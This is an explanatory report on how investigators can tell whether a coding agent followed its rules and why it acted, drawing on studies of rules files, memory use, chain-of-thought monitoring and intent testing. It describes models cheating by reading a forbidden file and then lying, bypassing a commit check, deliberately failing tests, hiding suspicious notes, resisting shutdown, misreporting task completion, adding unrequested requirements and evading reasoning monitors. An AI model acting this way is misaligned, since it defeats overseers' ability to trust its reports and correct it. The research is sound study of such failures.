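In October 2026, Dhuri tested four real agents with and without a rules file. Dhuri had first deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in a public archive, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent that used a DeepSeek model. Each worked on small programming projects with no file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral 280-word file. Tests that the agents couldn't read measured whether the finished code did what the task asked.

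| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI's drop came from one line in the file. The line required an idempotency key, a code that stops the same request from taking effect twice, for any operation that software might retry, such as a payment. Codex CLI added this requirement to operations where it wasn't part of the task. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the new code rejected their requests. Codex CLI's score fell on 6 of its 12 projects, and its messages mentioned the added requirement in all six.

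This is strong evidence that Codex CLI scored lower because it followed the rules file. The drop didn't occur with the neutral file, and the agent's code contained a specific feature that the rules file had asked for. Codex CLI's interpretation of the file was defensible. The file told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, but also to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement. The other three agents received the same text and gave more weight to the task. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict between the two instructions.

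In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. It also reported that all tests passed, which was true of the tests it had written itself. The 11 reports are therefore poor evidence of lying. They also come from only four projects, where later steps inherited the first step's mistake.

Dhuri ran each combination of agent, project and file only once, so chance could explain some differences between projects. Codex CLI's average drop was 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 53. The result also applies only to one rules file and one version of the agent, and a clearer line about idempotency might have caused no drop in Codex CLI.

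The study was less informative about security. Dhuri built four temptations, including a forbidden web address and planted instructions to send away an access token. Three of them could be run with a gate (software that blocks forbidden requests) between the agent and the service. Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but because of a scripting mistake, they ran only with it. The neutral-file condition ran only without it. Behind the gate, agents tried a forbidden action in 3 of 45 runs with no file and 2 of 45 with the rules file. Since the gate blocked every attempt, the study can't show whether the rules file would have prevented forbidden actions from succeeding.

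One result suggests that a rule did affect security. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given for the task, it tried to use a found token in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the request. The result with the neutral file makes it less likely that extra text explains the change. But there were only five runs per condition, and Dhuri looked at many secondary measures, so a difference like this could appear in one of them by chance.

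### Looking for use in a recorded run

All these experiments need new runs. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) presents MemUse, a method for checking completed runs for signs that the agent used its memory.

MemUse needs a recorder at the API boundary and software that marks which parts of each request came from memory. For each memory entry, MemUse checks whether the model received the whole text or only the beginning. It then removes the memory text from the recorded request, leaving the prior context, which is everything else the model could see. If the prior context already contains the same instruction as the memory entry, the agent's later compliance is weak evidence that it used the memory.

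The next step is to decide which actions can be attributed to an entry. These are the actions in its credit window, which opens with the first request that contains the entry and usually lasts until the end of the run. Removing the entry doesn't close the window by itself, because the agent may still act on something it read earlier. If the harness inserts the same entry again while the old copy is still visible, later actions are still attributed to the old copy. If the harness removes an entry and inserts it again later, the new copy starts its own window.

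An AI judge then reads the run and decides whether each entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent used it, and whether that helped or did harm. Separate software rejects the verdict if the judge hasn't opened the required parts of the record. For example, the judge can't call an entry unused without reading every step in the entry's credit window.

Xu and colleagues give the judge an example in which a memory entry says that a function called fetch() needs a delay between retries. The entry arrives at step 6, and the agent adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the memory. The right verdict depends on what the agent did at step 4:

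| Agent's behaviour at step 4 | Verdict on the entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that retries never wait and plans to add a delay | No use shown | The earlier plan explains the change |
| Asks whether the retries need a delay | Undetermined | The agent's own question or the entry could have led to the change |
| Only prints the function's code, which has no delay | Acted on | The entry was the only recorded source of the idea |

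The last verdict depends on a complete record of the agent's earlier reasoning. With a hosted model, the provider might have withheld reasoning in which the agent planned the delay, and the judge would then wrongly attribute the delay to the memory.

Xu and colleagues tested MemUse on 500 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. An agent using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna attempted each task four times with each of four memory set-ups (8,000 runs) and four times with no memory. It solved about 73% of the tasks with or without memory.

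Most of the delivered memories made no visible difference. On average, 71–99% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the set-up. The agent didn't use 51–80% of the relevant entries, meaning that it didn't act on them, mention them or use them to look up a fuller version. Repetition explains only part of this, because about half or more of these unused entries gave the agent new information.

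The agent acted on 714 entries. The judge rated 421 as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and couldn't classify the other 213. In one harmful case, a memory about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of a program, but the agent recovered and solved the task. About half of the entries first affected an action in a later step than the one in which they arrived, so an investigator who checked only the agent's next action would miss many of them.

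The final result of a task was a poor guide to whether memory had helped. In 71 runs, the agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four attempts without memory, but in 64 of those runs the judge found no memory entry that the agent had acted on. Chance probably explains many of these 64, since the runs without memory also differed from each other by about 18 tasks in each direction.

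MemUse assesses whether the agent used a memory within one run, not how its behaviour would have changed without that memory. In the last row of the table, the judge credits the entry even though a capable agent might have thought of the delay without it. A verdict of no use means only that the judge found no evidence of influence. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge agrees with people. They also gave the judge each task's correct solution, which an investigator of a real incident usually won't have.

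The method is particularly weak for prohibitions. An agent that obeys the production rule does nothing to production, so there may be no action to attribute to the rule. MemUse could detect that the agent used the rule if it planned to connect to production and changed that plan right after receiving the rule. But if the agent never considered connecting to production, the record would look the same whether or not the rule had worked. Repeated runs give much better evidence of whether a rule like this has an effect.

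### Why studies of obedience disagree

Other studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how well agents follow memory files, largely because they measure different things.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a configuration file to instruct Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked", which agents would not do by accident. In the main project, the comment appeared in none of 524 functions without the file and in 67.7% of functions with a 250-line version of it. Almost every appearance of the comment is therefore evidence that the agent used the file. Dhuri's bug count is weaker evidence of use, because the agents already avoided those bugs.

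Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan found no detectable effect from the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of files, or a second file that contradicted the instruction. The task mattered much more. In sessions with the file in the main project, the agent followed the instruction in 84% of functions when it built a button and 45% when it reorganised a sidebar. The agent also tended to follow the instruction less often as a session went on, although the pattern varied by task. In one type of file on a dashboard task, the share of functions with the comment fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% late in the session. McMillan noticed this decline during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs replication. The main models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, are also well behind the current ones.

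A rule can be present in every request and still affect the agent less near the end of a session, so investigators who test only the first few actions may overestimate its effect on later ones.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects instead of running experiments. They matched instructions in memory files with 6,541 code changes made by agents, and wrote scripts to check whether the changes complied. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions they could evaluate. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%.

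That average is close to McMillan's 67.7%, but it has a different meaning because Voria and colleagues had no matching changes from agents without the files. An instruction that agents always follow may be one they would have followed anyway, such as a naming style already used throughout the project. The figures for individual instructions are also rough. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change, so their compliance could only be 0% or 100%. When the researchers checked a sample of their scripts by hand, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly.

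Their method also covers only instructions that leave evidence in the code. It can't show whether an agent ran a checking tool as instructed, because the finished files look the same either way. For the same reason, it can't show whether an agent obeyed the production rule.

In some studies, the instructions may never reach the model. Dhuri reports that Yang, He and Zhou found that agents opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. Unlike with memory files, agents often have to find and open such policies themselves. A low rate of compliance with a policy that agents never opened is weak evidence of how they treat text they have received.

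Conflicting information can also change the result. Dhuri reports that Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices. After the researchers added one sentence to address this, the share of choices that matched the current code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The strong obedience in their study doesn't contradict the mixed results that Voria and colleagues found, because an agent can follow a file closely when choosing between two ways of writing code and still neglect an instruction about testing.

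Studies that measure only task success can miss a memory file's effect on an agent's behaviour. Voria and colleagues describe work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which memory files changed success rates only slightly but raised costs by about 20%. The agents also used tools named in the files far more often than other tools.

### When a past run cannot be repeated

An investigator usually wants to know about one session, such as the one in which the company's agent dropped the table. If the company saved the complete request and the provider still offers the same model, the company can resend the request many times, with and without the rule, to estimate how the rule affects sessions like that one. Resending the request can't recreate the random choices the model made in the original session.

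The estimates still limit the chance that the rule made the difference in a past session where the agent had the rule and left production alone. In the earlier example, the agent would leave production alone in 90 of every 100 sessions with the rule and 30 of every 100 without it. At most 30 of those 90 sessions would have had the same outcome without the rule, so the rule made the difference in at least 60. Without the rule, the agent would have touched production in 70 of the 100 sessions, so the rule made the difference in at most 70 of the 90. The chance is therefore between 67% and 78%, before allowing for the small number of test runs. In the example with 20 of 20 and 19 of 20, the same reasoning gives about 5%.

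In the company's actual session, the agent broke the rule. If the rule was in the input, it failed to prevent the command, but it might still prevent most accidents in similar sessions. By the estimates above, about 10 of every 100 sessions with the rule would end badly, and this could have been one of them. Investigators can't infer the agent's intent from the breach, but they can gather evidence about it through further reruns that change the situation.

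If the provider has retired the model or the company has lost the request, the investigator has only the record of the session. The best evidence that the agent used the file is then a distinctive detail in its output. In McMillan's tests, the "@tracked" comment appeared in 67.7% of functions when the agent had the file, and its true rate without the file was very probably below 0.73%. The comment is therefore at least 90 times as likely to appear in a function when the agent has the file. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the agent lacked the file, because about a third of the functions written with the file didn't have the comment either.

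The company could use a canary string in the same way, by adding an instruction to its memory file to start every database command with a comment containing the string. If the string appears in the command that dropped the table, and the model's input contained it only in that file, the file almost certainly affected that command. The company still couldn't tell whether the production rule, a few lines further down, had any influence.

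## What the agent's own explanations can show

The agent in the database case may have written its own account of why it dropped the table. An investigator could find that account in three places:

- The chain of thought, which might include a line such as "the test records are in the orders table, so I'll drop it".
- A summary of the chain of thought, which the provider produces for the customer.
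- The agent's answer to a question that someone asks later, such as "Why did you drop the production table?"

Only the chain of thought could have affected the command, because the model had it in its context when it wrote the command. The summary is a separate text that describes the chain of thought. The model writes the answer afterward, when the damage is already part of the conversation.

### What customers can read and keep

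OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full chain of thought. According to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers can get the following instead:

| Provider | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Only on request | Yes, by default, when OpenAI isn't storing the response |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Only on request for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5; by default for Opus 4.6 and earlier | Yes, with each block of reasoning |
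| Google, June 2026 (before Gemini 4) | Only on request, and sometimes empty | Yes, always |

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, so the wording isn't the agent's own. If production doesn't appear in the summary of the session, the agent may never have considered it, or the summarising model may have left it out. Anthropic says summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this because they can't decrypt the original.

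Customers who rely on default settings may have no readable reasoning. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that he looked for the model's reasoning in Claude Code's saved session logs and found only a 600-character encrypted signature. McCanna says getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

An empty summary doesn't mean that the model didn't reason. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describes missing summaries from the older o3 model, particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests do. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so the company could learn that the model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before the command, even if it couldn't read them.

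Asking the model to copy its reasoning into its reply is not a reliable way around this. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse such requests. Some of these models write short progress updates for the person watching between tool calls, and customers can request a summary of each one. An update such as "Found the test records, dropping the orders table" could reveal a misunderstanding that the final message omits.

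The company has to turn on summaries before an incident, because the harness sets this option on each request when it sends it. The company should also keep the encrypted blocks. Anthropic describes its version as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which its servers can decrypt. If the provider has deleted its own records, the company's block may be the only surviving copy, and the provider could in principle decrypt it for an investigation.

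### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they plant an influence of their own and check whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
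3. Select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

Suppose 80 of 200 answers switch to the option the hint suggests, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of those 80. The score is 30 ÷ 80, or about 38%. But models sometimes change their answers by chance. If 8 answers would have switched to that option without the hint, the hint caused only about 72 switches, and the score rises to about 42%.

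In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this method on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). That paper's own tests, on open-weight models in early 2026, gave much higher scores, but the scores depended on the judging method. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet judged the reasoning and 82.6% when a combination of keyword matching and a smaller model did. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

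The rise from 39% is poor evidence that models have become more faithful, because the studies used different questions, hints and judges. The ranking of the models in *Lie to Me* was the same under both judges, so the method is probably better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model leaves something out of its explanation.

Outsiders can run only part of this test on a hosted model. They can see whether a hint changes the answer, but they can't count how often the full reasoning mentions it. If they count mentions in the summaries instead, a low score could mean either that the model left the hint out of its reasoning or that the summariser dropped it.

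Hint tests show that something can change a model's output without appearing in its written reasoning. The tests use short questions, though, and an agent working through a long task may need to write down more of what affects its decisions. Even so, if the agent's chain of thought never mentioned the rule against writing to production, that would be only weak evidence that the rule had no influence.

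### Reading the reasoning to catch bad actions

An agent's written reasoning can be useful even when it isn't faithful. If an agent writes "I'll drop the production table, since it only holds test data", its stated reason may be false, but anyone who reads the line in time can stop the command. Researchers call this monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a good result on faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa.

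In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that when models reason in human language, reading that reasoning offers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safeguards.

An experiment that Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues describe on the Alignment Forum supports their case. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program returned a "higher" or "lower" hint that was correct only 70% of the time. The program's source code gave the location of the file that held the number, and the model sometimes cheated by reading that file.

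The researchers predicted whether the model would cheat from whether it considered cheating in its opening chain of thought, with an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of predictions of cheating that were right with the share of cheating runs they caught, and 1 is perfect.) They also report that the model considered cheating in 47.5% of its opening traces and cheated in 76.8% of runs. Those two rates would limit F1 to about 0.76 on the same runs, so the 0.92 score probably comes from a different set.

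The idea of cheating typically came up 88% of the way through a chain of thought that often ran to more than 300 paragraphs. A monitor with the full text could have caught it before the model ran any commands, while a customer with only a short summary might never have seen it.

The reasoning can also suggest explanations that an investigator wouldn't have thought of. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 deliberately failed an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The failure looked like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the instructions, and the results supported it. They got similar results with OpenAI's o3 but were less confident in them because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

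### Why monitoring is getting harder

The evidence against relying on chains of thought grew much stronger during 2026. In March, however, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. It concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. A higher score is worse for monitoring because the model can more easily keep incriminating text out of its reasoning. Forkast also links the problem to Astra's "recurrent depth", a design that lets the model do more of its computation without writing it out. OpenAI's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability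 compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors, though mostly when tests instructed them to. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These results show that Astra can hide its reasoning better than its predecessor, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary work.

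The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar decline from the institute's own tests of unreleased models. AISI's result matters because the institute, unlike OpenAI, was not evaluating its own product.

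*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can fail even when the task is hard enough that the model has to write out its working. One hope was that such tasks would prevent these failures, because a model can't easily hide working it has to write out. The tests covered only harmless behaviour, in models of up to 31 billion parameters. The paper also points out that a model could get a perfect score on its measure by listing every possible influence on its decision, which would be useless to an investigator who wanted to know which influence mattered.

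*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the relevant information, it may present the information in a form nobody can follow, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. The paper found that developers can train models to be easier to monitor, but it leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

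The company with the missing table can therefore learn more from what the reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. Suppose the provider released the full text and it included the line "the rule forbids this, but the developer asked for it". That would be good evidence that the model had considered the rule before it acted, though not that the developer's request was its real reason for acting. If the text contained no such line, the company would learn much less, and less still with newer models.

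### Asking the agent afterwards

Anyone with access to the agent can ask it why it acted, but the model remembers nothing of the session beyond the text in its input. Whether that text includes its earlier reasoning depends on the provider's rules:

- OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 normally drop the reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message. The GPT-5.6 models keep it by default.
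- OpenAI also removes the reasoning if the customer switches to a different family of models or resends the conversation from another organisation's account.
- With Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Anthropic models, the encrypted reasoning works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it.

An outside auditor who loads the transcript into a separate account may therefore be questioning a model that can't see why it acted and has to infer a motive from the transcript, as the auditor would. The company should ask its questions from the original account, with the same model, at the end of the unaltered conversation. Editing an earlier message can also make the newest models' reasoning unusable, which complicates any rerun that removes a rule but tries to keep the reasoning that followed it.

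Even when a model's reasoning is intact, its answer can depend heavily on how someone asks the question. Singh and colleagues questioned Kimi K2 Thinking after runs in which it had read the secret file. When they continued the conversation and asked whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they presented a run or a description of the task in a new prompt, as if someone else had done it, the model never called the solution legitimate.

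The model could evidently recognise the behaviour as cheating, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain its first-person answers. The researchers suggest that it had rationalised what it did. It may instead have been staying consistent with the conversation so far, in which it had already treated the file as a way to solve the problem. The 80% figure is also rough because it comes from only 20 answers, which gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%.

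They also told the model that the logs were unavailable and that it would be disqualified if its solution was illegitimate. In 4 of 20 cases, it then claimed to have found the number by binary search, a method of repeatedly halving the range. The trace showed this was false. The researchers take the lie as a sign that the model later considered its action deceptive, but not as proof that it meant to deceive anyone when it read the file.

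A confession would also be weak evidence. If the company's agent writes that it knew about the production rule and ignored it, it may only be describing the conversation, which now contains the rule, the command and a message from an upset developer.

Operators can also require the agent to give a justification for each tool call during the session. Singh and colleagues tried this with Kimi K2.5, whose task was to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority, and the model often added a warning to the email. Its justifications cited protecting investors in 97% of these runs, legal compliance in 96%, ethical concerns in 84% and human rights in 72%.

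However, removing the ethical problem from the files cut the share of runs with a warning from 65% to 35%, while changes aimed at the legal or investor concerns cut it by only about 10 points each. The justifications the model gave most often were therefore not the ones that most affected its behavior. When the researchers made the model rank five possible motives, it usually put human rights first, which fits the experimental results much better. A forced ranking may be more informative than an open question, but the researchers could tell which answer to believe only because they had changed the files and rerun the task.

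The model also predicted its own behaviour imperfectly. When given the start of a run and asked what it would do, it predicted that it would warn the investors 78% of the time, but it warned them in 65% of runs.

After an incident, the most useful questions to ask an agent are ones whose answers an investigator can check, such as "Which output led you to believe this was the test database?" rather than "Why did you do it?" If the agent cites a line in the table listing and the transcript contains it, an honest mistake becomes more plausible, and the company can include the same line in other runs to see whether the mistake recurs. If the line is missing, either the agent invented it or the transcript is incomplete, and the recorder at the API boundary can show which.

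## Inferring intent by changing the situation

An agent's motives should affect how it responds when the situation changes, regardless of what it writes about them. If the company's agent dropped the production table because it mistook that table for the test one, a clear label on the database should usually stop it. If the agent knew which table it was dropping, the label should matter much less. The company can add the label to a copy of its systems and rerun the session without access to the model's internals.

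### Defining intent so that it can be tested

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an agent as intending an outcome, roughly, if it wouldn't have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this definition. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

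Both papers turn this into a comparison of values. Take an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome O. The agent intends O if:

value of a ≤ value of a′ with O as a would have left it

Suppose that removing the test records is worth 10 to the company's agent and running a command is worth -1. Dropping the table is then worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent drops the table. If the test records were going to disappear anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the agent would no longer drop the table, so it intends to remove the test records. If the production orders were going to disappear anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still drop the table, so it doesn't intend to destroy the orders.

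Testing an agent with several motives requires more care. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone. Neither death passes the test by itself, but the two together do. The full definition therefore applies the test to groups of outcomes. The agent intends every outcome in a group that passes if no smaller part of it does.

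The answer also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. If the alternative is doing nothing, the company's agent may have dropped the table to remove the test records. If the alternative is deleting those records one by one, it may have dropped the table to save work.

Nobody outside the provider can inspect a hosted model's values, if it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of their definition of intent that relies only on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance would change how it acts. They told the 2023 model GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, it had intended to get the user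 to seek help.

The company could do the same by deleting the test records itself and then giving the agent the original request. If the agent finds nothing to delete and stops, it was probably trying to remove the test records. If it drops the production table anyway, it had some other reason.

The test can give a wrong result when the change also tells the agent something new. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along and given more weight to the danger once the user mentioned it. The company would face the same problem if it told its agent that somebody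 was going to delete the production orders anyway, because the word "production" could correct the agent's mistake.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on values if the agent chooses the best option in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

These definitions also leave out a case that the company cares about. An agent that knew it was destroying live orders, but only wanted to finish the clean-up, wouldn't count as intending the loss. A broader notion, "indirect intent", does include side effects that are almost certain. Researchers who investigate AI models therefore often use a simpler distinction between mistakes, where an agent causes harm without realising it, and knowing violations, where it knows that an action goes against the user's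 wishes and takes it anyway.

The right remedy depends on whether the agent was confused or broke the rule knowingly. Software that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them would probably be enough for a confused agent, but one that knowingly broke the rule might look for a way around the block.

### Testing rival explanations

*Model Incrimination* (2026) presents a protocol for telling these cases apart and tries it in six simulated tasks. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to collect possible explanations for what it did. They then change the prompt or the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour under some explanations and not others. Nobody has access to the model's true motive, so investigators judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree on it.

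The first step is harder with a hosted model, because a customer may have only a summary of the reasoning, and an explanation that nobody thinks of never gets tested. The company could take some explanations from the trace instead. Its predictions might look like this:

| Explanation | Show the server's name before each command | State that no request overrides the rule | Leave ten test records instead of 10,000 |
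|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took production for the test database | Far fewer drops | Little change | Little change |
| The agent treated the request as an exception to the rule | Little change | Far fewer drops | Little change |
| The agent knowingly dropped the whole table to save work | Little change | Some reduction at most | Far fewer drops |

No single column separates all three explanations, but the pattern across the columns does.

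Singh and colleagues used this approach to study a case of concealment. DeepSeek R1 took a simple maths test and found a note from "a previous instance" of itself. According to the note, that instance had made the questions easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 was then asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it answered no in 46.9% of runs.

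The researchers first checked whether R1 interpreted the question as covering the note. It evidently did, because when the note said that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 hid this in only 1 of 86 runs. When they then replaced the earlier instance with a whistleblowing employee but kept the stated reason of preventing use in weapons, concealment fell to 7.4%.

R1's reasoning suggested that it wanted to be consistent with its earlier self, but it might instead have found its own note more believable. The researchers compared how often R1 doubted the note and found similar rates, 12.2% for the earlier instance's note and 16.6% for the employee's. They also repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier instance while R1 was reasoning, which cut concealment from 46.9% to 33.0%. These results support the explanation that R1 was trying to be consistent. A customer of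 a hosted model could change the note in the same way, but measuring doubt and removing sentences both require the full reasoning text.

Testing one change at a time can miss a motive. In the investor-email experiment with Kimi K2.5, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely affected how often the model added a warning (65% against 59%). After the researchers removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The stronger motives had masked the effect of a weaker one.

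A further test can also correct an explanation that looked settled. Removing the ethical problem had the largest effect on the warnings, which suggested that the model was acting on principle. But when the researchers changed who would receive the email, Kimi K2.5 added a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. It seems to have been protecting people with money at stake more than exposing wrongdoing.

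### The shortcut that Kimi K2 Thinking took

One case in *Model Incrimination* resembles a problem that many developers will have had with coding agents. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to improve a software library's type checking, which tests whether each piece of data is of the kind the code expects. The model had to add a check that runs before every commit (a change saved to the project's history), and to add and commit a small marker file.

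The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes arguments that its approach was more proper than the user's.

To test whether Kimi was avoiding work, the researchers reduced the number of type errors it had to fix. The workaround rate fell smoothly along with the number of errors, as expected if Kimi was avoiding work. They also tested whether Kimi mistakenly thought it shouldn't fix the errors. If it did, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when the researchers described the situation as someone else's, but it never did. Together, these results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding effort.

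The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the workaround. An agent that knows this has a reason to hide what it did, so they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing every error, but the researchers never saw this.

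Kimi's not hiding the workaround is weak evidence that it thought it was doing nothing wrong. Kimi may have recognised the choice of review as a test, or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have known that the user would disapprove but been unwilling to hide the workaround, as a person might cut a corner at work but not lie about it. Nobody had shown that the test would catch a model that had something to hide. The researchers concluded that Kimi really had avoided effort and that they had no substantial evidence of a knowing violation, but they acknowledged that they could easily be wrong.

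### When a clearer instruction removes the behaviour

In two other cases, models that seemed to be protecting themselves mostly stopped when researchers clarified what the user wanted. In one, DeepSeek R1 had failed the arithmetic test on purpose, and its reasoning had shown confusion about what the user wanted. Singh and colleagues removed a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, and marked the passage about losing abilities after a high score as meant only for developers. In a separate edit, they moved that passage into a list of past changes, which made clear that the consequences still applied but the user hadn't meant the model to see them.

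Combining the edits cut R1's rate of deliberate failure from 60.5% to 4.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. R1 still had the same reason to protect itself, so confusion about the instructions explains its behaviour much better than self-preservation does. The conclusion about o3 is less certain, because other researchers dispute it and one of the investigators later regretted how strongly they had worded it.

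In the other case, several models solving a series of maths problems received a message that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Although it had been told at the start to allow this, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 84% of runs. In some of the others, it tried to disable the shutdown script. When researchers stated that the shutdown instruction took precedence over everything else, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when they added that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths was finished, so it had probably resisted in order to finish its task, rather than to survive.

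Clearer wording doesn't always stop a model from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

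An agent may also follow a clearer instruction while still having a motive to break it. Suppose the company's agent stops dropping the table once the rule says that no request overrides it. The agent may have misunderstood the old rule, or it may have understood it and found the new wording harder to ignore. The company would need another test to distinguish these explanations, such as asking the agent in a new session whether the old rule allowed the command.

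### How far a result should shift the odds

A result counts in favour of an explanation to the extent that the explanation made the result more likely than its rival did:

new odds of a mistake = old odds × P(result | mistake) ÷ P(result | knowing violation)

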